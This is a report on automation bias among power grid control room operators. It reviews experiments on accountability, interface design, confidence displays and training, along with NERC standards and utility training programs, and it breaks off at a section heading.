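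In both cases a researcher was present as an authority figure, so Wilkins tested whether accountability works without one. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in the players' and partners' individual scores, but not significantly in their combined score. Accountability may not explain these differences, since people who think nobody is recording a game have less reason to take it seriously.

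The experiments were short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. An operator who explains decisions every month for five years might keep checking the advice, or might learn which answers satisfy the reviewer.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

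One explanation is that professionals already feel answerable, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, a memo telling certified grid operators that they are accountable would also add little. The link between feeling accountable and checking does not show that one causes the other. Conscientiousness may lead pilots to both, and Mosier and colleagues found the link in an analysis they ran after seeing their planned comparison fail.

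*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report by the same research group, also concerned people who perceived themselves as accountable. It covered two groups of participants. Because it may overlap with the later publications, it should not count as independent confirmation.

### Newer tests with AI advice

In *Check the box!* (2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based system. Some received general information, some were told that the system could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Information about errors increased checking, but the reminder about responsibility did not. Like the pilot study, this result suggests that telling people they are responsible is not enough. The study did not test what happens when people expect to explain their decisions.

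*Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) examined people's usual ways of making decisions. Those who tended to leave decisions to others were more likely to ask for ChatGPT's answer, spent less time on its explanation and reported relying on it more. More vigilant decision-makers spent longer on the explanations. These are differences between people, so they don't show that holding operators accountable would make them more vigilant.

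Pressure to perform may work similarly to accountability. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that pressure improved decisions made with AI advice. But someone can stand to lose money on a wrong answer without having to explain it, so this finding supports debriefs only indirectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, is a more direct test. Participants forecast demand for a product while researchers vary how accountable the participants are for the AI's errors. The results may be relevant to wind and load forecasts. For now, the best evidence that accountability reduces errors comes from students using much older aids.

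### A one-line reason in the log

A utility could ask operators to log their decision and the evidence for it in one line before they accept or reject an advisory with serious consequences.

| Log entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Accepted, tool recommended it" | Very little, because it gives no evidence |
| "Accepted. Model matches outage list. Expect line A below 95 per cent" | Compare the evidence and the prediction with recorded data |
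| "Rejected. Meter at other end shows no overload" | Find out which meter was right |
| "Accepted unchecked. Small change, fair weather" | Judge whether the stakes justified skipping the check |

The last entry should be acceptable. Operators cannot check everything, and if they are punished for admitting this in the log, they will record checks they never made.

Accepting and rejecting an advisory should take the same effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If operators can log an acceptance with one click but have to write a sentence to log a rejection, they will have an incentive to follow the tool.

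A reviewer can read a small random sample of an operator's logged decisions. Suppose an operator logs 300 decisions a month and gives no usable evidence for 60 of them. If the reviewer picks 15 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 60 is about 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96 per cent. Because the operator cannot know which entries the reviewer will pick, they have a reason to take care with all of them.

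The reviewer's views are harder to hide because, as Wilkins points out, people in real workplaces usually know whom they answer to. A utility could rotate the reviewer's role among experienced operators from other shifts and ask them not to reveal what they think of the tool. The cases reviewed should include some where the advice turned out to be right, so that operators can't infer from an invitation to a debrief that something went wrong.

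Fewer errors among students in a laboratory don't show that such a log works for control room operators. A utility could test it on the simulator by telling half its crews before a scenario that they will have to explain their decisions, and telling the other half only afterwards. If the crews told beforehand follow fewer wrong advisories without rejecting more correct ones, expecting to explain their decisions has helped.

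### Grading the process and the outcome

Operators can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). An operator who checks three independent readings and still accepts wrong advice has followed a good process despite the bad outcome, while one who accepts correct advice without checking has reached a good outcome by luck.

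A ten-month forecasting tournament gives a reason to consider outcomes in debriefs. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than those who answered for neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led people to share knowledge more effectively, which helped others who read their reasoning. People accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

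The tournament's forecasters had ten months of results to learn from, but a grid operator may see only a handful of wrong advisories in a year, too few to separate skill from luck. A debrief could therefore grade how the operator made each decision, then check the grades against outcomes pooled over many decisions. The reviewer should grade each decision before looking up its outcome, so that a bad result does not make a sensible decision look careless.

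### Defensive decisions and late reasons

Accountability can encourage operators to protect themselves instead of the grid. Suppose a tool is right 97 per cent of the time and the operator has no time to check its advice. Following a wrong advisory loses 500 minutes of staff time, and rejecting a correct one loses 50. The operator should accept the advice, because accepting loses 15 minutes on average (0.03 × 500) and rejecting loses 48.5 minutes (0.97 × 50).

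Suppose 30 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, and managers question operators about every wrong advisory they follow but only one in 50 of the correct ones they reject. Accepting everything leads to 30 interviews and rejecting everything leads to about 19, so an operator who wants to avoid interviews will reject good advice. If managers ask only about rejected advice, operators will tend to follow bad advice instead. Reviewers therefore have to sample both kinds of decision at the same rate.

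Operators can also decide first and find a reason later. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions sometimes "remembered" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. Some of the Berlin students likewise reported that abnormal readings had been normal. A debrief that relies on memory may therefore collect sincere but false reasons, so the reviewer needs a recording of what was on the screen.

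Writing down the reason for a decision before acting helps, but operators may then defend the decision because they have committed to it. The written entry can make it easier to back down by naming the reading that would change the decision, such as "will reverse if line A rises". The operator on the next shift can reconsider the decision without having to defend it.

In an emergency, writing even a one-line entry may take too long. At 20 seconds each, 100 entries would take 33 minutes of a shift, and ten would take just over three. If the tool gives most of its advice during storms, operators would have to write most of the entries then. In Wilkins's experiment, accountability did not significantly change any of six workload ratings, but a study of 40 people playing a game is not enough to show that the same is true in a control room. When a delay could cause damage, operators should be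 free to act first, knowing that they may be asked to explain their decisions later from recorded calls and data.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for a failure over which that person had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators took a control panel light to mean that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

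A justification log could make this worse. If the tool's network model is out of date and an operator follows its advice, the log records who accepted the recommendation but not who failed to update the model. The software should therefore record its version and the age of its data with every entry. The utility could also give the same case to several other operators on the simulator. If most of them accept the advice too, the cause is more likely to be the tool or the training than one person's carelessness.

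It is unfair to hold an operator answerable for a choice that the software has already made. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), a simulated AI either let human overseers choose from six possible actions or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The paper argues that such restrictions can improve safety but weaken the link between the overseer's actions and the result, and can turn the overseer into a scapegoat. A grid operator who has only one available action and ten seconds to take it is in much the same position.

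Operators should still be accountable for their decisions. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that software can weaken users' sense of responsibility. It is fairer to question each party about what it controls. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, notes that a system's supplier controls its design, while the organisation using it controls many of the working conditions that contribute to automation bias. After a wrong advisory, a utility should question its vendor, engineers and managers as well as the operator.

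North American grid rules put the main legal burden on companies. NERC's reliability standards apply to the utilities and reliability coordinators registered with it, and in the United States these companies pay the penalties for violations. A company keeps its duties under the standards even when it buys recommendations from a vendor. Control room operators do not pay the company's fines, but they must hold NERC certification, which NERC can revoke for serious misconduct.

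Employers can still discipline or dismiss operators. NERC has warned about shifting blame to them, but much of their protection depends on the utility's own policy. Before the first log entry, the utility should state in writing who may read the log and whether managers may use it in a disciplinary case.

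## Training compared with interface design as the remedy

A utility that questions its vendor after a wrong advisory can also ask the vendor to change the software. Safety engineers usually prefer design changes to training. They remove a hazard if they can, put a barrier in front of it if they cannot, and use warnings and training last, because a machine guard still works when the worker is tired. By this reasoning, a display that keeps bad advice from misleading operators is better than a course that teaches them to catch it.

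The best-known support for this view comes from Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support the weaker claim that training and some displays each reduce some errors but have not eliminated them.

### How far the 2010 conclusion goes

In 2010, much of the available evidence on training came from students who heard a short instruction and started work soon afterwards. Skitka's comparison of one- and two-person crews is especially useful because it tested both training and a display change, the word "Verify", in the same experiment.

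In the one early experiment that allows a direct comparison, training did better than interface design, although the design change was a very weak one, a prompt that appeared with every instruction. Explaining omission and commission errors to crews reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third. The difference was about 0.75 within-group standard deviations, which researchers would call medium to large. The prompt had no effect, even though its comparison had about 48 crews in each group and the training comparison had only about 32.

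Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training did not prevent the bias, but it may still reduce it. In the experiment that Reichenbach and colleagues published the same year, students who had already seen an aid fail followed its next wrong diagnosis less often than those who had not.

Later work with an AI-based hiring tool also suggests that instructions can help. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the 93 participants in *Check the box!* saw a dashboard with a suitability score for each applicant. All of them could verify the score by opening more detailed pages, but those who had learned that the system could make errors checked more.

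Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 papers and found the bias to be "fairly robust and generic" across fields. They list training and accountability among the things that reduce it, along with design features such as showing up-to-date confidence levels and giving information instead of recommendations. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, the fields most prominent in this research include aviation, healthcare, bail decisions and the military, all of which differ somewhat from work in a grid control room.

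### Wrong advice and missing advice

In the process-control experiment mentioned earlier, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, 2015) tested which failures designers should try hardest to avoid. An aid that had worked perfectly either disappeared or gave wrong advice, while a control group had no aid.

When the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. These gains reversed when the aid gave wrong advice or none, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attributed to complacency. Earlier comparisons had been harder to interpret because participants had different expectations of the two failures.

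With alarms, too, false alerts cause more trouble than misses, but the harm comes from repetition. An operator can check and dismiss a single false alert, but will learn to ignore the alarm if false alerts are frequent. Wrong advice does harm the first time, because it gives the operator a plausible answer and the operator stops looking.

If a missing diagnosis does less harm than a wrong one, a tool could withhold its advice whenever it is likely to be wrong. The Berlin experiment with three versions of AFIRA, the aid that diagnosed faults on a simulated spacecraft, gives a rough idea of when this would pay. Students working alone misdiagnosed about 9 per cent of ordinary faults, and 43 per cent of those with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis. If they never rejected a correct diagnosis, then:

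- errors with the advice shown = chance that the advice is wrong × 0.43
- errors with the advice withheld = 0.09

The students' error rates with and without the advice are equal when the advice has a 21 per cent chance of being wrong (0.09 / 0.43). Above that, they would have done better without it. The hypothetical grid tool from earlier sections is wrong in 41 per cent of its storm diagnoses. At the students' error rates, showing those diagnoses would lead to about 18 errors in every 100 cases, compared with 9 if the tool withheld them. But if operators misdiagnosed half of all storm trips unaided, withholding the diagnoses would lead to 50 errors instead of 9. A utility has to measure how well its operators work alone before it can set the threshold for showing advice.

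### Showing how confident the tool is

Wickens and colleagues recommended a milder remedy: keep showing the advice, but mark it when the tool's confidence is low so that operators can decide case by case whether to check it. In the earlier storm example, where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 2.5 per cent, the operator can accept an advisory marked with 99 per cent confidence and check one marked with 90 per cent.

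In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested the effect of showing pilots how confident an automated aid was. They gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Because the participants were experienced professionals using a machine-learning tool in a simulator, the result is more relevant to certified operators than those of most student experiments.

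A confidence display helps operators only if the number it shows is accurate. A tool that marked every diagnosis 97 per cent would still mislead them in a storm. Text produced by a language model may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that fluent, assured wording can convey more confidence than the output deserves, although none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. The vendor of a grid tool that writes its advisories in sentences could at least place the measured error rate beside the text and remove phrases such as "clearly caused by".

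### Warning about unfamiliar conditions

A confidence figure can be badly wrong when the inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. Designers can add a separate check that warns the operator when a new case falls outside those data.

The simplest version records the highest and lowest value of each input. If the training cases never had more than two lines out of service, the software warns the operator when a third line trips. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a cold morning, very little wind and a particular pair of lines out, each of which has occurred separately. A better version measures how far the whole case is from the nearest training cases, but an engineer still has to choose the distance that triggers a warning.

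Suppose such a warning appears on 45 of the hypothetical tool's 50 storm diagnoses and on 38 of its 950 ordinary ones. As before, a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error loses 100 minutes.

| How the operator chooses what to check | Advisories checked | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 400 minutes |
| Checks when the software warns | 83 | about 1,340 minutes |
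| Has learned to check whenever a storm warning is in force | 80 | about 1,504 minutes |

In this example the simple rule taught in class slightly outperforms the software, but the software can also flag conditions that the course designers did not anticipate. Nearly half of its warnings concern ordinary cases, in which the tool's advice is right 99 per cent of the time. Operators may start to ignore the warnings if they have not learned why a warning can be worth checking even when the advice is usually right.

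### Giving information in place of a recommendation

A tool can also leave the choice of action to the operator. For example, it could show that line A is overloaded and list the lines and power plants that contribute most to its load, without recommending that the operator open line B. The operator then has to think about the grid before acting, and any error in the tool's output is not presented as an instruction to follow.

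In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments that fit the comparison. In the first, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that either identified where ice had formed (on the wing or the tail) or also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid and often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. The second experiment tested military command decisions, and accuracy fell most when the aid was wrong and had named a single best option.

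Other results do not fit. In an early experiment on the same type of spacecraft simulator, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, and coped better when it failed completely. However, they had a fixed time to object, so time pressure may explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues' own experiment found no significant difference in commission errors between three degrees of automation. But even the simplest aid gave a diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether withholding it would have helped.

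In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), De Vries, Franke and Schrills had 11 physicians and 10 medical students treat forearm fractures in children using two simulated AI systems. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for them, while the other gave feedback on the user's own hypotheses. Three of the 12 cases contained wrong advice. The study found no significant difference between how physicians and students responded to the change of system.

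Accuracy when the advice is wrong matters most for calibrated reliance. The gap between experts and novices in these cases was medium-sized, but with 21 people a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). De Vries and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to use a less automated system well. Their table labels the direction of the differences inconsistently, so the figures only weakly support this suggestion. It is still plausible, because an operator who cannot work out a change in generation without help gains little from a tool that leaves the choice open.

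Removing the recommendation also deprives operators of help whenever it would have been right. If choosing an action without it takes an operator four minutes longer, and the tool would have given 100 sound recommendations a shift, the change adds more than six hours of work per shift. A utility could reserve the information-only display for switching that might start a cascade.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

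A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think before they can use a tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One made people decide first and then showed them the AI's advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. The 199 participants chose ingredients to change in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice.

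The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with displays that showed only the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A utility might therefore find that its most careful operators benefit from such a display while the others try to bypass it.

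In a grid control room, the software could prompt the operator to name the faulty equipment before it displays its own diagnosis. If the two diagnoses differ, the operator looks for a reading that would distinguish between them. This gives a single operator some of the independence of a colleague who has not seen the advice. A log entry explaining a decision does not offer the same independence, because the operator writes it after seeing the tool's recommendation.

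Having operators decide before they see the tool's recommendation can have two drawbacks. Research on accountability found that people who have committed themselves to an answer tend to defend it, so an operator who has just entered a wrong diagnosis may reject a correct one from the tool. A test of the design therefore has to count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice. Deciding first also adds delay. At five minutes each, doing so for the four riskiest recommendations of a shift takes 20 minutes, but doing so for 100 would take more than eight hours.

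### The alarm monitor that grid rules already require

One design remedy is already mandatory on the North American grid. NERC's standard TOP-010-1(i) requires transmission operators (the companies that run the high-voltage lines) and balancing authorities (which keep generation and demand equal) to have an alarm process monitor that notifies control room operators when the software behind their real-time alarms fails. A parallel standard, IRO-018-1(i), applies to reliability coordinators. The requirement addresses the kind of failure that stopped FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

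Such a monitor is often a "watchdog", a separate program that alerts the operator when the alarm software stops sending a regular signal. At FirstEnergy, every expected process was running after the restart while the alarms stayed frozen, so a watchdog that checked only whether the program was running would have missed the failure. A safer watchdog sends a test event through the whole system every minute and alerts the operator if no alarm results.

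A monitor that alerts operators when the alarm system fails is a better remedy than a course reminding them that alarms can fail. Nobody can stay suspicious of a silent screen for years. With the monitor, operators only have to respond to the failure instead of discovering it themselves.

The standard also requires transmission operators to have procedures for indicating the quality of their real-time data and analysis to control room operators. It does not require a recommendation to include an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A machine-learning tool could give confident but wrong advice for hours without triggering the alarm process monitor, because the alarm software would be working normally.

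### What design leaves for training

Engineers can build safeguards only against failures they have thought of. The industry adopted its rule on alarm monitors after a blackout showed the need for it. Until someone identifies the next unforeseen failure, an operator who compares the tool's output with independent readings may be the only protection against it.

A display is also useful only to operators who can interpret it. An alert that the alarms have failed does little for an operator who has never monitored the grid without them. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions on the same screen misled very experienced radiologists, who could judge the image without help, less often than inexperienced ones.

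| Failure | What the design can do | What the operator still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm software stalls | Alert the control room | How to watch the grid by hand, and whom to call |
| The tool's network model is out of date | Flag differences from the outage list | How to find out which is right |
| Conditions lie outside the training data | Warn, or withhold the advice | How to diagnose the fault unaided |
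| The tool is confidently wrong in familiar conditions | Make the operator decide first | How to recognise and use contrary evidence |

Military experience also suggests that the interface is only part of the remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. These measures can reduce automation bias, but mishaps remain possible, especially under stress. Comparing two services cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of their other differences.

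The best recent evidence for combining training with interface design is the trial of 72 AI-trained physicians described earlier, in which on-screen ratings and accuracy figures raised scores. The design therefore improved on training alone, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the design would have worked as well without training.

A utility could answer both questions by testing four groups of operators on the simulator: one with the present display and no new course, one with the course, one with a confidence display, and one with both. If the display prevents 40 per cent of commission errors and the course prevents a third of those that remain, the combination would reduce 100 errors to 40. The fourth group is worth including because the combination would prevent fewer errors than this if both remedies help with the same easy cases.

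Cost and timing may determine which remedy comes first. A training department can write an exercise on wrong advisories within weeks, but a new display has to wait for the vendor and for testing. The utility can start with the course and write display requirements into its next software contract. If trainees keep missing the same kind of error after good instruction, those requirements should address that error first.

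## What utilities train operators to do with automated tools today

Utilities rarely publish their course material, so public sources cover only part of what operators learn. NERC recommends training operators to question automated tools, and a US national laboratory is trying out courses that come close to doing so. Routine exercises mostly cover situations in which a tool has stopped working. Many machine-learning tools that would recommend actions in real time are still prototypes, which may be one reason training for them is scarce.

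### Tools in and near the control room

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity load. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other looks for unusual prices in the electricity market. Only the first is likely to affect how operators run the grid. ERCOT also writes that machine learning "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations, but does not list this as a current use.

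PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, has also experimented with AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four lessons from this work and five needs a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it running. According to the paper, the benefits are likely to take time.

California's grid operator is piloting a language-model tool that helps staff manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expect the prototype to help staff check requests faster and give operators a better picture of the grid if it meets its targets. The tool does not tell operators how to respond to an overload, but its mistakes could still affect them because planned outages determine which lines are available on a given day.

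In July 2025, California's operators were testing the four agents in an AI outage management tool (programs that each handle part of the work) one at a time. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the company did this because AI systems can make things up. The company hoped to have the tool available by December, but California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls it a pilot. Operators who test software this way see some of its errors before they have to rely on it, but colleagues who start using it later would need a course to get the same experience.

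The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has a tool closer to real-time advice, an application called aLLarMa that lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* lists it as a prototype, with plans to use real data in 2025. EPRI had added basic suggested actions by March 2026, according to its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026*. The presentation points to a public demonstration but names no control room that uses the tool live.

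EPRI also promotes aLLarMa for training operators. The tool gives novices longer explanations, with more context, than it gives experts. This could help a novice learn to read alarms, but someone who has learned from the tool may have little independent knowledge to help them catch its mistakes. EPRI claims that the design's safeguards "eliminate hallucinations" but offers no test results. An instructor should not repeat the claim to trainees until the utility has tested it.

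eGridGPT is a more direct adviser, intended to give recommendations to control room operators. It appears in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, a US national laboratory.

*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the power engineers' association CIGRE, gives the best international picture. A working group with many European members surveyed 109 people, 58 of them from system operators, in 26 countries. The group chose five uses to study in detail: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment by camera, and relieving overloaded lines. Four of these could produce advisories for a control room.

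The working group warned that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI decisions affect operations. But its survey, conducted from late 2022 to early 2023, covered uses, barriers and what helps companies adopt the technology. It does not show what European operators learn about questioning these tools.

### What NERC recommends

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, with a survey that received 47 responses. Of these, 38 per cent (about 18) reported using such tools for prediction, and 30 per cent (about 14) reported a ban on public AI tools. These counts assume that everyone answered both questions. Even if NERC had drawn the 47 at random, the true share using prediction tools could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. Operators may also still use private AI tools where public ones are banned.

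NERC advises utilities to train operators to "trust but verify". It also recommends that training cover changes in a tool's reliability and use high-fidelity simulation. Telling operators to verify is weak on its own. In Skitka's experiment, ordering students to verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors. Operators also need to know which readings would verify a tool's advice and to get practice at finding contradictions.

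The advice about reliability is more useful. If a tool is wrong equally often in every exercise, trainees never have to adjust how much they trust it. An instructor could instead run the same tool through a calm morning, when it is nearly always right, and then through an ice storm, when it is often wrong. A good trainee would check its advice rarely in the morning and much more often in the storm. High-fidelity simulation helps because the trainee also has calls to answer and other lines to watch, as on a real shift.

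NERC also warns that forcing operators to pay extreme attention can backfire. For example, checking every routine advisory could take hours away from watching the grid, so "trust but verify" cannot mean verifying everything. Utilities don't have to follow the white paper's guidance, and NERC's survey does not show how many do.

Some advice to grid operators focuses on getting people to use the tools. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems*, from Australia's energy market operator, AEMO, recommends that system operators consider how best to establish trust in AI "to ensure utilisation and therefore business value." A course that aims for calibrated reliance also has to teach operators to trust a tool less in conditions where it performs poorly.

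### PNNL's courses for operators

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has trained operators from four utilities in its replica control room. During the exercises, the trainer stopped to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated each answer from 1 to 5. In Fallon's example, operators had to predict how the arming of a remedial action scheme would change during the day. This resembles the predict-then-observe exercise described earlier.

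The researchers found that these questions missed part of the operators' thinking. The operators moved quickly from understanding the situation to planning what to do, and they considered what might upset the plan. Alarms were particularly difficult, and rotating between desks made them harder. The researchers suggested using the same terms at every desk and linking help files to the alarms.

#### The critical thinking course

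PNNL's current project is a 12-hour course in critical thinking. Fallon presented it in April 2026 but reported no results. The course starts with a refresher and an unguided simulator exercise. Trainees then take lessons on assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action, with exercises and debriefings. The course ends with a case study that several operators work through together.

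Instructors assess whether trainees found all the relevant information, drew the right conclusion from it and could name the assumptions behind that conclusion. These skills would help an operator question an advisory. But Fallon's sample exercise asks trainees to respond to a generator trip, and this does not test whether they notice that a tool is wrong. The first and last exercises also differ in how many people take part, so a better score at the end might come from teamwork rather than the lessons.

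PNNL encourages utilities to send people by offering credit hours that operators need to keep their NERC certification. It also has an AI literacy module for people without a technical background, which includes the data-sorting exercise described earlier. PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* offers utilities help with training on bias and with deciding how far to trust new tools. Utilities can request these services, but their availability does not show what training most operators receive.

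#### Scoring which displays an operator opens

The course designers plan to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. They use two scores:

- content accuracy = correct displays opened / (correct displays opened + extra displays + missed displays)
- order accuracy = longest run of shared displays in the right order / all shared displays

The displays in the second score's "run" may have others between them. Suppose the best sequence after a generator trips is the alarm list, the generation display, the network diagram, the voltages and the line flows. A trainee opens the alarm list, the network diagram, the generation display, a weather map and the voltages. Four displays are correct, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. Three of the four shared displays are in the right order, so order accuracy is 3/4, or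 0.75.

An instructor has to read the scores together. A trainee who opens only the alarm list gets a perfect 1 for order, because a single display cannot be out of order, but only 0.2 for content.

The scores could also penalise healthy suspicion. If a tool gives wrong advice because its network model is out of date, a trainee might open all five displays and then the outage list, which reveals the mistake. Unless the best sequence includes the outage list, this trainee scores 0.83 for content, while one who opens only the five displays scores 1. Exercises with wrong advice therefore need their own best sequence. Even then, the scores record only what trainees open, so the Berlin students who looked at every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis would have scored well.

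### A recommender tested on one engineer

PNNL has also tested how a person works with ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*). When contingency analysis shows that losing a line or transformer would push equipment beyond its limits, ACAT recommends a remedy.

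The pilot had one participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with experience of control room operation, not a serving operator. After a day that included training, he solved seven problems on a simulated grid, both with ACAT and without it.

He often ignored the tool. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate its advice before he could use it. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, and he solved every scenario without doing so. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than working out a solution himself.

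Wenskovitch and colleagues describe this as disuse, but some of his distrust was reasonable. Cutting off customers is a last resort, so there is reason to distrust a tool that suggests it unnecessarily. In one scenario, though, ACAT seems to have helped. The researchers scored how much he changed on the grid to solve the problem, and a lower score was better. His score fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, although he took about 15 minutes instead of eight. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because he had already met the problem once and a repeat without ACAT also lowered the score to 285.

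The times are even harder to interpret. He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, but in three of those four he did the ACAT version first, when he knew the grid least. With only one participant, the researchers could not separate the effect of the tool from that of practice.

The pilot is more useful for finding problems to fix before a course begins. The developers would need to replace the numbers with names, but training could address another of the operator's complaints, that he had not seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was. He needed to see a set of its past recommendations, both right and wrong, from the same grid.

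The pilot also showed that an operator's own ideas need checking. In one scenario, the engineer found a complete solution on the test console. He then took fewer steps on the console that represented the live grid, confident that they would be enough, and left equipment outside its limits. An instructor who looked only for excessive trust in software would have missed this mistake.

### Drills for a lost tool

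The nearest routine equivalent to failure-exposure training is a drill in which operators lose the state estimator or the whole energy management system, the software that also includes SCADA and contingency analysis. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires a yearly test of the plan for losing a control centre's functions, for example. A drill on losing only the state estimator might go like this:

1. The instructor stops the estimator on the training simulator, which leaves contingency analysis without a current model of the grid.
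2. The operators report the loss and ask the reliability coordinator to watch for overloads in their area.
3. They monitor the meter readings and use studies that engineers prepared earlier to judge which losses the grid could survive.
4. When the estimator returns, they compare its results with the meters before relying on it again.

If the whole system fails, they may also have to move to a backup centre or telephone substations for readings. FirstEnergy's operators needed these skills in 2003 but did not know that their alarms had stopped.

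In one of PNNL's scenarios, the contingency analysis could not reach a solution, so the engineer had only the written procedures and, in one version, advice from ACAT. He dealt with the problem both times but trusted the procedures much more. An instructor could run a similar drill in which the recommender gives wrong advice while the tool operators normally use to check it is unavailable.

Ordinary drills on losing a tool do not teach operators to notice when a tool is wrong. When a screen goes blank or an instructor announces a failure, operators already know that the tool cannot help and only have to take over its work. They do not have to find a reason to doubt it first, as they would if it gave a plausible wrong answer. The one-week process-control experiment described earlier also suggests that practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to the other.

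A frozen display is harder to notice than a blank screen but easier to notice than an out-of-date network model. The timestamp can reveal that the display has frozen, whereas a tool with an out-of-date model may update every few seconds and still be wrong.

A utility that already runs a drill in which the state estimator stops could add a harder task to it. Twenty minutes before stopping the estimator, the instructor opens a line on the simulated grid but leaves it in service in the estimator's model. The estimator keeps producing results, and contingency analysis shows no problem. The operator can find the mistake because the line's meter reads zero. The instructor would have to test this beforehand, because an estimator can sometimes detect measurements that do not fit its model.

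The instructor should grade the two parts separately. If only the second part is graded, an operator could accept the wrong results for all 20 minutes and still pass by handling the loss of the estimator well. Some drills should also leave the model correct, so that operators do not learn to distrust the estimator whenever a drill begins. Public examples of exercises in which a working tool misleads operators are hard to find, though utilities may well run them without publishing them.

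## Whether PER-005-2 requires training on tool failures

PER-005-2, the North American standard for training grid operators, does not mention decision-support tools or how they fail. It requires companies to base training on the tasks their operators perform. If operators perform a task with a machine-learning recommender, a sound analysis of that task would include how to tell when the advice is wrong. But a company that left this out would probably pass an audit, unless its own records showed that its operators needed the training.

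### Where the standard applies

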